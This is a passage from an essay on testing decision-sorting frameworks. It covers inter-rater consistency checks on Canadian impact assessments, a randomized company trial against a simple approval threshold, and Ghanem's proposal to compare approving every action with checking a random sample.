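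Canada could run this test fairly cheaply because its departments publish their completed assessments. Researchers could give the project descriptions to independent teams, have them fill in the questionnaire themselves, and count how many projects end up at a different level. If the teams often disagreed about reversibility, officials would know to rewrite that question.

The second test is whether sorting improves outcomes. A company with 60 kinds of decision could pick 30 at random, allocate those with a framework, and leave the rest to managers' usual judgment. After a year it could compare losses, delays and staff costs between the two groups. It should also try a simple rule, such as requiring human approval for anything that could lose more than 10,000 euros, because an elaborate framework that does no better isn't worth the extra time.

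Such an experiment would probably miss the disasters that matter most, because a year is too short for them to occur. Planting the same mistakes in both groups would help. Ghanem suggests testing one part of this by comparing approval of every action with checks on a random sample. The prediction is that checking a sample will catch more mistakes than approving every action when there are many actions. Ghanem says this would be refuted if people who approve every action catch just as many mistakes as the volume rises.
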